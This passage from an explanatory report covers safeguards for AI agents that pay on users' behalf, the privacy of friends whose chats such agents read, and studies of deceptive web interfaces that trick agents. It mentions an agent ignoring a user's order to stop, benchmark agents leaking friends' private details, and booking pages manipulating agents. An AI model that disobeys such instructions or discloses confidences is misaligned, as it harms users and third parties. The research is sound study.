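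The agent never receives the account password and can't touch the rest of the user's money. Its card balance acts as the spending limit, and the user can move money in or out at any time. WeChat promised that the AI "can't spend a cent" without the user's final authorisation, according to DoNews's *微信支付AI专属卡发布，实现从智能推荐到下单支付的自动化消费* (2026).

Confirming a payment on the phone is better than confirming it in the agent's own window. WorkBuddy runs on a computer, so it can't tap "Allow" itself, as the models in the Android experiment did. An agent that also operated the phone could try. According to KrASIA (2026), which translated a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, the user must also enter a password before the money leaves. That would stop such an agent too, as long as it didn't know the password.

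### Opening the card to outside agents

Tencent soon let other companies' agents use the card. It had already added the agent QClaw, and on 31 August it announced support for OpenClaw and DeepSeek's agent software, Harness. According to Phoenix Tech's *微信支付AI专属卡接入DeepSeek Harness和OpenClaw* (2026), a user installs a plug-in with a one-line command and links the card at the first payment. The agent can then buy from more than 700 paid services on SkillHub, Tencent's marketplace of functions for agents. TechNode's *WeChat Pay expands AI AgentPay Card to DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw* (2026) confirms that these payments still need approval on the phone.

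If OpenClaw had been shopping when it ignored Summer Yue's instructions to stop, it could have placed hundreds of unwanted orders, but each card payment would have waited for her approval on her phone. The card is a sensible safeguard because agents sometimes disobey, and it works even when they do.

Tencent is more open here than it was with the Doubao phone. An outside agent that pays with the card doesn't need to see the user's chats or tap through WeChat. The user authorises the agent and WeChat Pay agrees to serve it, so this is close to dual authorisation, though only for payments.

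It also divides responsibility. A WeChat Pay representative told 36Kr that the agent's platform decides how to interpret a request and what to recommend, while WeChat Pay "only steps in at the final payment stage". That division is reasonable for OpenClaw, over which Tencent has little control, but less convincing for WorkBuddy, because Tencent makes both the agent and the wallet.

WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users, according to Tencent's third-quarter results, published in November 2026. WeChat and its Chinese version, Weixin, had a combined 1.449 billion monthly accounts at the end of September. Both figures measure the card's potential reach. Many WorkBuddy users presumably use it for office work and have never paid for anything with it.

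### Alipay's Ah Bao

Alipay, the other large Chinese wallet, has introduced Ah Bao, an AI agent that serves as an interface to its whole app. A user can ask for nearby milk tea coupons, and Ah Bao finds the offers and handles the coupon, the order and the payment in one conversation. Alipay opened it for public testing around the time of WeChat's card. Caixin reported on 16 June that Alipay stressed it had not applied AI to asset management, so the agent shouldn't change a user's investments.

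The two designs give the wallet company different amounts of influence:

| | WeChat Pay's AI card | Alipay's Ah Bao |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversation takes place | In WorkBuddy or an outside agent | In the Alipay app |
| Who recommends the purchase | The agent's platform | Alipay's agent |
| Main limit on losses | The money the user has moved to the card | A limit on authorised spending |
| Other safeguards the company describes | Confirmation of every payment | Identity checks and a record of every action the agent takes |

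Alipay's figures for Ah Bao mostly measure how much it can offer, and none of those below measure how often people let it buy something. According to KrASIA, Ah Bao supports 72 common tasks and can draw on more than 8,000 services and a million mini-programs. Alipay announced in July that its 30 million points in shops and other places where people can tap their phones would also join the AI network.

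Many early users came just to chat. An Alipay representative said the company was surprised that people asked Ah Bao odd questions to see how it would respond. Chatting changes the wallet's role in a purchase. Alipay used to appear after the customer had chosen a drink, and now it can help choose one. It also runs Xiaoyu, an agent that coordinates coupons and marketing offers for merchants. The same company advises the buyer and helps the seller, and a spending limit does not address that conflict of interest.

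In September Alipay said it would go further with a wallet agent that manages AI payments. TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026) lists recurring purchases and assisted booking among its functions. The agent is to rely on a framework called KYA, which covers an agent's identity, intent, authorisation and behaviour. Recurring purchases raise a problem that WeChat's card avoids. Automating them saves little work if the user has to confirm each one, but without confirmation somebody has to be able to prove later what the user allowed.

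### What a signature adds

A payment mandate is meant to prove what the user authorized. It records what an agent may buy and for how much, and the user's device usually signs it with a private key kept on the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the agent later changes 120 euros to 121, the check fails.

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, and Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol. Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, in March 2026. They cover different parts of a purchase and can work together:

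| Protocol | What carries a signature | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The user's advance instructions or the finished order | Whether the purchase matches what the user agreed to |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's request to a shop's website | Whether an agent that Visa recognises sent this request, to this shop, a short time ago |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The card issuer's link to the user, the user's instructions and the agent's choice | Whether the agent that made the purchase had this cardholder's permission |

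Visa's protocol addresses an issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which is whether shopping agents identify themselves. It lets a shop tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot and see whether the agent is there to browse or to pay. The shop can still turn the agent away.

### Buying with the user present

In the dinner for five, the restaurant might ask for payment in advance, with five set menus at 24 euros each. If the user is there to approve the order, a purchase under the original version of Google's protocol goes roughly like this:

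1. The agent asks the restaurant for a table on Friday and five menus.
2. The restaurant's system prepares an order with the date, the menus, the cancellation terms and the total of 120 euros. It signs the order, which commits the restaurant to that price.
3. The user's phone shows the order on a screen that the agent doesn't control. The user approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the phone signs. Google calls the result a cart mandate.
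4. The card network and the user's bank receive a separate payment mandate. It tells them that an agent took part and that the user was present.
5. The restaurant checks that the user signed the same order that it had signed. The bank checks the card and the amount, runs its usual fraud checks and may ask the user for further proof of identity.
6. The bank approves the payment, and the restaurant confirms the booking.

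The third step does most of the work because, as with Muse's approval prompts, the agent can't misstate what the user is agreeing to.

The bank doesn't need the menu to approve the payment, so it can work with the shorter record. If there is a dispute, the restaurant can produce the full order. How much that helps depends on the complaint:

| The user's complaint | What the records show |
|---|---|
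| "The restaurant charged me 150 euros" | Both sides signed for 120, so the user should win |
| "I never ordered this" | The user's phone signed the order, though somebody else may have been holding it |
| "The table is for the wrong Friday" | The date in the order, which counts against a user who overlooked it |
| "The agent told me every other restaurant was full" | Nothing, because the order doesn't include the agent's advice |

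For the first complaint, a signed order is much better evidence than most people have today. An ordinary card statement shows a name and an amount, so the customer has to find an email or a screenshot to prove the agreed price.

### Buying while the user is away

The user may prefer to hand over the whole job on Monday and hear on Thursday that a table is booked. In that case, they sign what Google calls an intent mandate before the agent has found anything. The mandate could allow one prepaid dinner for five, on Friday or Saturday, for no more than 125 euros in total. It could also name acceptable restaurants, require a refundable booking and expire on Thursday at noon.

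When the agent finds a table, the restaurant signs the order as before, but the user doesn't, so the restaurant and the bank have to rely on the mandate from Monday. Software can easily check that 120 is less than 125 and that the deadline hasn't passed. Instructions in ordinary language, such as "somewhere quiet that Maria can get to by tram", are harder to check. If a restaurant isn't sure that its offer fits, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

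Delegated purchases also leave weaker evidence. When the user is present, the phone signs the exact order. After a delegated purchase, there is a signed instruction and a finished order, and the two sides can dispute whether the order fits the instruction. In Mastercard's design, the agent also signs its choice, which shows which agent made it but doesn't settle disputes such as whether a restaurant beside a tram depot counts as quiet.

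A precise mandate is easier to enforce but more likely to fail. If the user allows only three named restaurants and all are full, the agent can't book a table. An agent allowed to choose any restaurant in the city will surely find one, but it may be a bad one. A mandate can also reveal too much. A restaurant that learns the limit is 125 euros has less reason to offer the five menus for 95. Mastercard's design lets the agent show each party only the parts of the record it needs, which should help keep the limit private.

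WeChat's card avoids these difficulties by not allowing delegated purchases. The user has to approve each purchase on their phone, which is tiresome for routine orders and can lead to approval fatigue when there are many. This seems the right choice for a product that was new in June 2026, because a company can relax the confirmation requirement later, once it knows how often its agents make mistakes.

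### Authorised, but badly advised

The user in the earlier example complained that the agent had called every other restaurant full. If the agent's claim were false and the user had reluctantly signed for the only table on offer, at 200 euros, every check would still succeed, because the restaurant offered that price, the user accepted it, and the agent changed nothing along the way.

The signatures may even leave the user worse off, because they give the restaurant and the bank strong proof that the user saw the price and agreed to it. Without that proof, the user could at least argue that the order was a misunderstanding. The restaurant and the bank have no reason to examine what the agent said beforehand, and the restaurant may have done nothing wrong.

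Delegated purchases make bad advice even harder to notice. If the agent pays 125 euros when an equally good restaurant would have charged 95, the user loses 30 euros, but the payment still complies with the mandate. An agent that favours the first offer it receives, as those in *Magentic Marketplace* did, could overpay every week without exceeding a spending limit.

A wallet could preserve more of the evidence if the agent signed the reason it gave the user and the offers it had looked at, and attached both to the order. The reason could still be false, but the user could check it later. If the agent had written that every other restaurant was full, for example, the user could ask one of them. The reason might refer to a friend's allergy or the user's salary, so the record should probably stay with the user unless there is a dispute.

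Alipay's plan to check an agent's intent and behaviour might cover some of this. Comparing a purchase with the user's request would catch an agent that booked for six people when the user asked for five. Judging whether the agent's advice was good is much harder, and with Ah Bao, Alipay would be judging its own agent.

### How much a limit can save

A spending limit protects the user even when nobody detects the fraud or mistake. If a wallet lets an agent spend up to 50 euros per payment and 150 euros per day without asking, an attacker who controls the agent can make three 50-euro payments a day. If the user notices after *d* days, the loss is at most 150 × *d* euros.

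A fixed balance, like that of WeChat's card, adds a second ceiling. The last column assumes that the user put 400 euros on the card and hasn't added more:

| Days until the user notices | Limit of 150 euros a day | Limit of 75 euros a day | 150 euros a day, with 400 on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| 3 | 450 | 225 | 400 |
| 7 | 1,050 | 525 | 400 |
| 30 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 400 |

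Noticing unwanted payments sooner often helps more than lowering the limit. Someone with a daily limit of 150 euros who checks their account once a week could lose up to 1,050 euros between checks. Halving the limit would reduce that maximum to 525 euros, while reading a daily summary would reduce it to 150 without restricting the agent.

The formula counts days as the wallet does, so if the limit resets at midnight, an attacker who starts at 23:50 can take 150 euros before midnight and another 150 just after it. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents this. Each agent also has its own limit, so a user who gives two agents the same limits could lose 300 euros a day.

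The limit of 50 euros per payment doesn't change the daily maximum, but an attacker needs at least three payments to reach it, which gives the user three chances to see a notification. The limit also blocks the 120-euro dinner, so the wallet should let the user approve larger payments individually instead of raising the limit permanently.

Requiring confirmation of every payment reduces the expected loss, but less so if the agent can keep asking after a refusal. If users approved 46% of the attacker's requests, the rate for flagged actions in Yan's study, the attacker would need an average of about 3 ÷ 0.46 = 6.5 requests to get three payments through and reach the daily limit. If the wallet instead froze the card after the first refusal, the expected number of payments on the first day would be 0.46 + 0.46² + 0.46³, or about 0.77, for an expected loss of roughly 38 euros instead of 150.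 The calculation treats each decision as independent, and people with real money at stake might refuse more often. Even so, a refusal is a strong sign that something is wrong, and a wallet should act on it.

### Sending money to friends

Card purchases have a protection that most transfers lack. A restaurant that accepts cards has a contract with a bank and must follow the card network's dispute rules. If the restaurant never serves the dinner, the customer's bank can reclaim the money through the restaurant's bank, a process called a chargeback. A friend who receives 24 euros has signed no such contract. Once the money arrives, the wallet company usually needs the friend's cooperation to return it, and a thief will already have moved it elsewhere.

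So far, signed mandates have helped least where this protection is missing. The first version of Google's protocol covered card payments and left bank transfers and electronic wallets for later. The uses Tencent has announced for its AI card are also purchases, such as restaurant deals and paid services.

People also check a friend's request less carefully than a stranger's. The name is familiar, earlier messages make the account look genuine, and refusing could be awkward. An agent that reads the chats has similar reasons to trust a friend's request. If Maria writes after the dinner that she paid for the taxi and would like 24 euros, the request fits everything the agent has read about the evening. But someone who had stolen Maria's account could read the same conversation and send an equally plausible request.

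A mandate can prove that the user agreed to send 24 euros to a certain account, but not that Maria wrote the message. A cautious agent would therefore pay friends only at accounts the user has paid before, and ask the user to phone Maria if she gave a new one. A wallet could also hold the first transfer to any new account for a few hours, which would annoy some people but leave time to cancel.

Spending limits don't cover money that the agent asks other people to send. Suppose an attacker makes the agent ask 50 of the user's contacts to send 24 euros each to the attacker's account, and half of them pay. The contacts lose 600 euros, but none of it counts toward the user's daily spending limit of 150 euros. A daily limit on how many people an agent may ask for money would be easy to add, and it could be low, since splitting a dinner bill with four friends takes only four requests.

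### Who bears the loss

Tencent lists three safeguards for the card: a separate account, the user's control of the balance and confirmation of every order. They don't include refunds for bad purchases. Similarly, Google's protocol supplies evidence but leaves the question of who pays to existing payment rules.

China Merchants Bank's older terms for ordinary accounts, since updated, suggest how a bank might treat a payment that the user confirmed. They regarded any transaction made with a password, text-message code, fingerprint or face scan as the customer's own unless the customer could conclusively prove otherwise (招商银行, 2022). The terms are only an analogy, but a similar rule for agents would put most of the risk on the user. Someone who used a password to confirm the wrong order couldn't prove that somebody else had done it.

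Insurance fills part of the gap. The Chinese insurer ZhongAn's 2026 terms for stolen WeChat Pay funds, *个人微信支付账户资金被盗损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）*, cover money in the WeChat balance, where the AI card's money is held. ZhongAn pays if criminals steal the user's password or a security tool such as a verification code and use it to take the money. The terms exclude losses that the user caused on purpose or through gross negligence.

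This cover would seem to include losses to a thief who got hold of the user's phone and codes and emptied the AI card. It is much harder to say whether it includes a payment to a fake restaurant that a malicious booking page tricked the agent into proposing, because the user confirms the payment and nobody steals a password. It probably doesn't include the bill at an expensive restaurant that the agent recommended for a false reason.

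Payment law may give users rights that no contract can remove, and these rights vary by country. Otherwise, a user who has followed bad advice often has the best chance of getting the money back through the merchant's refund policy. A restaurant that offers free cancellation will return the 200 euros regardless of who chose the table, so an agent that books early should prefer a refundable offer even if it costs a little more.

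## Friends and contacts who never agreed

A spending limit or a payment mandate protects the person who set up the agent, but their friends have no such controls. An agent arranging the dinner for five reads messages from four other people, who didn't install it, received no approval prompt and may not know it exists. Two products from 2026 raise this problem in different ways. OpenAI's lets a user's assistant read old conversations, while Tencent's has the user's assistant talk to a friend's assistant.

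### ChatGPT in Apple Messages

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced a plugin that lets ChatGPT search old texts, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies in the Messages app on Macs. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists some requests that OpenAI suggests, such as checking the user's calendar and offering a friend a few free evenings, or finding birthdays in the messages and adding them to the calendar. The plugin can also summarise who the user talks to and what about, which The Next Web considers more revealing than writing a text (*OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*).

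The user must install the plugin and grant it several macOS permissions, including Full Disk Access, the broad permission that came up in the dispute over Meta's Muse. Nobody asks the other people in the conversations for their consent. They don't get a notification either, which the security expert Paul Walsh complained about to Sataua (2026) in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*.

OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't index the messages in advance and reads them only when a request requires it. By default, ChatGPT stores its conversations with the user on the Mac, including any texts it has drawn on. If the user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, those texts are stored there too. They can stay there until the user deletes them, and can affect what ChatGPT remembers about the user. A friend's message may therefore end up on OpenAI's servers because of a setting the friend can't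 see.

Sources disagree about where texts are processed, which is a separate question from where they are stored. The law firm Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?* reports OpenAI as saying that processing, like storage, is local by default. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* warns that OpenAI processes the conversation whenever somebody uses ChatGPT. The warning is probably more accurate when the model has to read a message to answer a question, because ChatGPT's models normally run on OpenAI's servers.

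Users can approve each outgoing message or let ChatGPT send them automatically. In October, iClarified (2026) described a known fault in which turning off approval prompts may leave the plugin unable to show the confirmation it needs, and so unable to send anything. This is safer for the user's friends than a fault that sends messages without approval.

Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout told Sataua that the word was a little too strong, since the feature is off by default and the user has to grant access. Richardson is right that the user has agreed to it, but Walsh's complaint is mainly about the user's friends, who cannot turn the feature off.

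### When two assistants talk first

In Tencent's September test, called Xiaowei AI Social, a friend's assistant answers on the friend's behalf. According to TechNode, the two people's assistants can arrange a meal, compare schedules or find out whether the friend might be interested in something. The assistants exchange information first, and the two people step in only to give authorisation and make key decisions. The test was internal, and Tencent had not yet announced a release.

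This could be better for the friends than having someone else's assistant search their messages. If the user's Xiaowei asks whether Maria is free on Friday, Maria's Xiaowei can check her plans and answer "no" without giving a reason or showing her calendar to the user's assistant. Maria may also find it easier to decline through an assistant than to tell a friend directly.

The risk comes from what the assistants say before anyone steps in. If Maria's Xiaowei answers that she has a hospital appointment on Friday, her later approval of the date of the dinner doesn't undo the disclosure. Questions about whether she wants to come are even more delicate, because an honest answer might be that she has been avoiding one of the other guests, which she would never have written herself. It is unclear whether Tencent counts such an answer as a key decision, but it should, because the disclosure may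 matter much more to Maria than the date.

### A friend's illness and five parameters

The theory of contextual integrity helps explain why the hospital appointment is a problem even though Maria's own assistant disclosed it. Helen Nissenbaum, who set out the theory in a 2004 law review article, defined privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information is passed on, such as in confidence). Changing any of the five can make an appropriate flow inappropriate.

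Suppose Maria has told the user in a private chat that she is having chemotherapy and that strong smells make her sick. The user's agent finds this message while choosing the restaurant, rules out a fish restaurant and explains the choice to the group:

| Parameter | Maria tells the user | The agent reads the chat | The agent tells the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maria | The user, by granting access | The agent |
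| Recipient | The user | The agent, and perhaps the company that runs its model | The three other friends |
| Subject | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Type of information | Her illness | Her illness | Her illness |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | For whatever task the user sets | To explain the choice of restaurant |

The last flow is clearly improper, since Maria spoke in confidence to one person and now three more know. The middle one is harder to judge. Maria would probably be glad if the user remembered about the smells, and writing them down in a notebook wouldn't betray her. But a notebook, unlike the agent, doesn't send its contents to a company. Even if the user agrees to let the agent read the chat, they can't change the condition on which Maria told them about her illness.

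The agent can do its job without the last flow. It could propose a restaurant with mild food and a terrace and give no reason, or mention only the terrace. It also has to be careful with searches, because looking up "restaurants suitable during chemotherapy" along with Maria's name reveals her illness to the search service, even if none of the friends find out.

### How Facebook apps collected data on friends

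One person's consent has exposed other people's data before. Until the mid-2010s, Facebook users who installed an outside app could also give it information about their friends, such as the pages those friends had liked. In 2013 and 2014, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz made by the academic Aleksandr Kogan, who passed data from it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the data might cover up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who installed the quiz.

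A small number of those users had also shared their private messages, including messages from friends. This is the closest precedent for the ChatGPT plugin, but Kogan's app copied data in bulk, whereas the plugin reads messages on request and stores them on the user's Mac by default. A person who installs the plugin therefore does not necessarily expose 320 others to the same degree.

Facebook had already changed its rules before the scandal broke, so that an app could get data about a user's friends only if those friends had also authorised it. Facebook could do this because it controlled the interface through which apps got the data. Apple can't restrict the plugin in the same way, because the plugin relies on general macOS permissions rather than an interface Apple built for it. Sataua asked Apple whether it was considering more safeguards for such cases and got no immediate reply.

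### Can agents keep a confidence?

An agent that has read about Maria's illness might still not disclose it. Early tests examined single agents working for one user. Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues built *AgentDAM* in 2025 to test whether agents used only the data a task needed. The agents worked on realistic imitations of websites and received material that included irrelevant private details. Agents based on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models sometimes used those details, though instructions about privacy reduced the leaks.

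*CIMemories*, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, tested whether models with a long memory withhold personal details that are inappropriate to share. The researchers invented users with more than 100 personal details each, and set tasks that required some details but not others. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the details it should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed only 0.1% on a single task, but the share it had revealed at least once grew to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. A low leak rate per task therefore does little to protect a friend whose messages an agent can read for years.

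A test published in 2026 comes closer to Xiaowei AI Social. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *AgentSocialBench*, created more than 300 scenarios in which agents serve different people in one social network. The people had invented profiles covering health, money, work and other areas, with labels for how sensitive each fact was. Eight models played the agents. Another model then read the conversations and counted how many of the private facts had come out, either openly or as a hint. In these four situations, the agents had no instructions about privacy:

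| Situation | Example | Private facts leaked, from best to worst model |
|---|---|---|
| One user's agents work together across areas of life | A health agent helps a social agent plan a hike for a user with cancer | 40% to 67% |
| An agent talks to another person for its user | Planning a birthday dinner without revealing the user's high blood pressure or debts | 21% to 30% |
| Two users' agents talk to each other | Arranging joint workouts without revealing a heart condition | 14% to 29% |
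| Several people and agents share a group chat | A family plans a party while one member hides the loss of a job | 16% to 30% |

Crossing from one domain to another was the hardest part, even when all the agents worked for the same person. Some of those leaks may have stayed among the user's own agents, which would make them less harmful than a leak to a friend. The third row is the closest to Xiaowei AI Social. At these rates, if Maria's assistant knew five things she wanted to keep from the user, it would reveal roughly one of them.

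Wang and Jiang gave the agents explicit privacy rules, acceptable vague wordings for sensitive facts and a checklist to go through before sharing anything, but these instructions helped little. Leaks in the first three situations fell from 36% to 32% on average, while leaks in scenarios with three or more participants rose from 11% to 13%. The vague wordings were part of the reason. An agent that would otherwise have said nothing about a user's diet now mentioned "health considerations", which counts as a hint. Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox, and suggest that agents should learn to sometimes leave a subject out altogether.

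Open disclosures dropped sharply, but these totals understate how much the instructions helped because they count a vague hint the same as a stated diagnosis. Most people would rather have an agent mention "health considerations" than chemotherapy, although even the vaguer phrase may lead close friends to ask questions.

All eight models complied at least 99% of the time when the scenario labelled each recipient as a close friend, a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger and gave rules for what each could know. But contact lists rarely have such labels. An agent in WeChat would have to work out from the social graph who counts as close, and frequent messages could mislead it because they may come from a boss.

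It is less clear whether agents leak more in groups. Wang and Jiang found about as many leaks in group chats as when an agent spoke to one person. But *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites another test, MuP-PET, in which assistants acting for one user leaked substantially more in groups, where each disclosure has to be appropriate for everybody present. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to disclose private details after seeing other agents do so. If five assistants planned the dinner together, one careless assistant might make the other four less discreet.

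The models that Wang and Jiang tested are no longer the newest, but the problem persists. *AgentCIScope* (October 2026) shows an agent based on GPT-6 Astra breaking privacy norms while preparing an update on a job candidate from emails and documents. Across its tests, agents were much better at protecting obvious identifiers, such as card numbers, than details that are sensitive only in context, such as somebody's tastes. A chat remark about smells, as in Maria's case, is the second kind of detail, so agents are less likely to protect it.

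Most of these tests are also slightly easier than Maria's case. They check whether an agent protects its user, whose secrets are usually marked in a profile. Maria isn't the user, and nobody has marked her message as secret. *PiSAs* (2026) is closer to her case because it tests systems that several people share and records who may see each piece of information. A better system design reduced the leaks, but even the best models didn't reliably keep information from people who had no right to it. The safest design would therefore keep Maria's medical messages away from the agent unless the task requires them, instead of relying on the agent not to reveal them.

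### A profile for less than three dollars

Agents can learn a lot about people even without access to private messages. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plays a curious stranger. It starts with little more than a person's name and workplace or university, searches public sources and assembles a profile. More than 90% of the facts it reported were correct. A profile took less than 10 minutes and cost less than $3.

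The agent is good at combining details that seem harmless separately. In one example, someone posts a conference's acceptance email with their name hidden and mentions that it is their first paper. In another post, they praise the food near campus, and the platform shows the city they posted from. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors. Together, these details can reveal the person's name.

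A stranger with a list of 150 contacts could use an AI agent to profile all of them for under $450. This would take at most 25 hours if the agent profiled them one at a time, and much less if several agents worked at once. At 90% accuracy, a profile of 50 facts would contain five errors, which could also harm people, for example if a recruiter relied on them.

Chen and colleagues used public data, so their figures don't show what an agent could learn from chats. Private messages would presumably make it easier to profile people, because friends tell each other things they would never publish. A user could do this without bad intentions. Someone who asks for gift ideas for Maria may get a small profile of her tastes, her health and the state of her relationship, then forget about it while the conversation stays in the cloud.

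### The chance that some contact has an agent

A person who avoids AI agents can still be exposed through any friend who uses one. Suppose a share *p* of people connect an agent to their chats, and a person has *k* contacts with whom they have exchanged messages. Each contact has no agent with probability 1 − *p*. If the contacts decide independently of one another, the probability that none of them has one is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one contact's agent can read their chats is therefore:

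1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 2% and *k* = 150, this is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. The table gives some other cases:

| Share of people with an agent | 50 contacts | 150 contacts | 500 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

For someone with 150 contacts, the chance that at least one of them has connected an agent stays below 5% only if no more than about one person in 2,900 connects one. So in practice, individuals can't protect themselves by declining to use agents.

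However, the 95% chance that at least one contact has an agent overstates the person's exposure. If 2% of people have agents, an average of three contacts out of 150 do, so conversations with the other 147 remain out of reach. If the person tells secrets to only five close friends, the chance that at least one of them has an agent is under 10%. An agent may also never read a chat it has access to. The ChatGPT plugin, for instance, opens a conversation only when the user's request needs it.

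The independence assumption is unrealistic too, because friends influence each other and often have similar jobs and devices. Suppose 3.5% of contacts have an agent for half the population, and 0.5% do for the other half. The average is still 2%, but the chance of exposure is over 99% in the first group and 53% in the second, or about 76% overall. People with many friends in the technology industry bear more of the risk, while others are safer than the simple formula suggests.

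Nobody has published a reliable figure for *p*. The Messages plugin needs a fairly recent Mac, which limits its share, but companies can increase the number of connected agents quickly. OpenAI's "dots" are assistants that work across a user's apps and look for ways to help before the user asks. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they are on by default for Enterprise customers. If Tencent gave Xiaowei access to all WeChat users' chats, *p* would jump to nearly 100% on WeChat, and the formula would no longer be needed. Tencent already carries those messages, so the main change would be what its software does with them.

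### "They could have taken a screenshot"

One reply is that anyone who receives a message can already show it to somebody else, forward it or paste it into a chatbot. Freedom of the Press Foundation calls the plugin more a "human trust problem" than a technical one, since a contact could just as easily take screenshots and store them with any cloud provider. On this view, Maria took the risk when she told the user about her illness, and she should choose friends who respect her privacy.

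Sharing a single message with an AI without the sender's agreement seems acceptable. If a user asks ChatGPT how to answer their friend Maria kindly and includes her last text, the user has made a choice about that text, much as they would when asking a sister for advice. Maria might mind, but a ban would be excessive. Users have also long been able to search old messages by keyword without anyone's permission, and that seems fine.

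This argument is much less convincing for an agent with standing access to the whole archive. To take a screenshot, the user has to look at the message and decide to share it, and may then remember that Maria spoke in confidence. When an agent searches years of chats for a restaurant, the user has no such chance to reconsider and may have forgotten that the message exists. Walsh similarly distinguishes a screenshot, which breaks one person's trust, from the plugin, which lets a third party into the conversation.

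The effort of searching through messages has also protected friends' privacy, although no one promised them that protection. Few people would go through thousands of messages to find out who in their circle is ill, short of money or about to separate, but an agent could do so in response to a single request.

Some fixes wouldn't require consent from all 150 contacts, a requirement that would make the agent nearly useless. Processing messages on the user's device would keep them from another company, and Apple planned to add similar features to Siri in autumn 2026, using its own privacy-protecting servers for harder requests. Messaging apps could also let a sender close a chat to agents, much as some already let people set messages to disappear. The user could still read and even photograph Maria's message, but the agent couldn't read it while looking for a restaurant. A visible notice that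 a participant has connected an agent would also help, although it would tell everyone in the chat something about that participant. For the dinner, the user could ask the four friends whether there's anything they can't eat, and let Maria decide how much to explain.

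## Experiments on agents that meet deceptive interfaces

To book the dinner for five, an agent has to use a page that the restaurant or a booking company designed, perhaps to sell more than the user wants. Dark patterns on such pages exploit human habits, such as skimming text and leaving checkboxes as they are. Experiments so far give little evidence that agents are harder to trick than people, even though agents don't get tired or embarrassed. The newest models do resist some tricks better than their predecessors.

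### What dark patterns do to people

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010, and researchers have since sorted the tricks into types. An influential classification from 2018, which *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) summarises, has five: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Later versions add social pressure, such as false urgency. On a restaurant's booking page, some familiar tricks might look like this:

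| Trick | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden costs | The menu costs 24 euros a head, but a service charge appears on the last page |
| Preselected options | A box that adds a donation is already ticked |
| Obstruction | Booking takes one click, but cancelling takes a phone call |
| False urgency | A timer counts down to the loss of a table that nobody else wants |
| Nagging | The page keeps asking the user to turn on notifications |

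In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer agencies abroad found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined, and several on 67% (cited in Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*). A 2023 European Commission check found manipulative practices in 148 of 399 online shops, or 37% (cited in Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*). These figures depend heavily on what the inspectors count.

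Two controlled experiments described in *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) show that deceptive interfaces work on people. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that designs such as hidden information, trick questions and obstruction made people substantially more likely to sign up for services they didn't want, and that less educated people were more susceptible. Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from cookie banners raised consent by more than 20 percentage points.

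Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, recruited 200 people for web tasks such as buying a bouquet. People ended up with the unwanted result 31% of the time on pages with a trick, and never on the same pages without one. Slipping extras into the order was the most effective trick, working 55% of the time, while false urgency worked 23% of the time.

### How often the tricks work on agents

Four research teams published tests of agents on deceptive interfaces between September and December 2025. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. The sites resembled popular shops, social networks and video services, and each contained one trick. Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four sites on which they could switch tricks on and off. Guo and colleagues inserted tricks into 55 live commercial websites as the pages loaded. DECEPTICON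 has 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones.

| Test | Tasks | How often the tricks worked on agents | On people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 16, with one trick each | 6 of 16 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash; none for OpenAI's Operator, which stopped to ask 5 times | 28% |
| Guo and colleagues | 313 on live websites | 32% to 38%, with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% |
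| Ersoy and colleagues | 88 combinations of a task and a trick | 12% to 72% for six agents that used GPT-4o, and 41% on average | Not tested |
| Cuvin and colleagues | 600 on artificial websites | 60% to 79%, with models including GPT-5 and o3 | 31% |

The studies disagree about whether deceptive interfaces fool agents more often than people. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference, while in DECEPTICON the tricks worked about twice as often on agents as on people. *Don't Click That*, a 2026 study of deceptive interfaces, suggests that rates vary between tests partly because DECEPTICON forces the agent to deal with the trick, whereas an agent in a longer task may finish or fail without encountering it.

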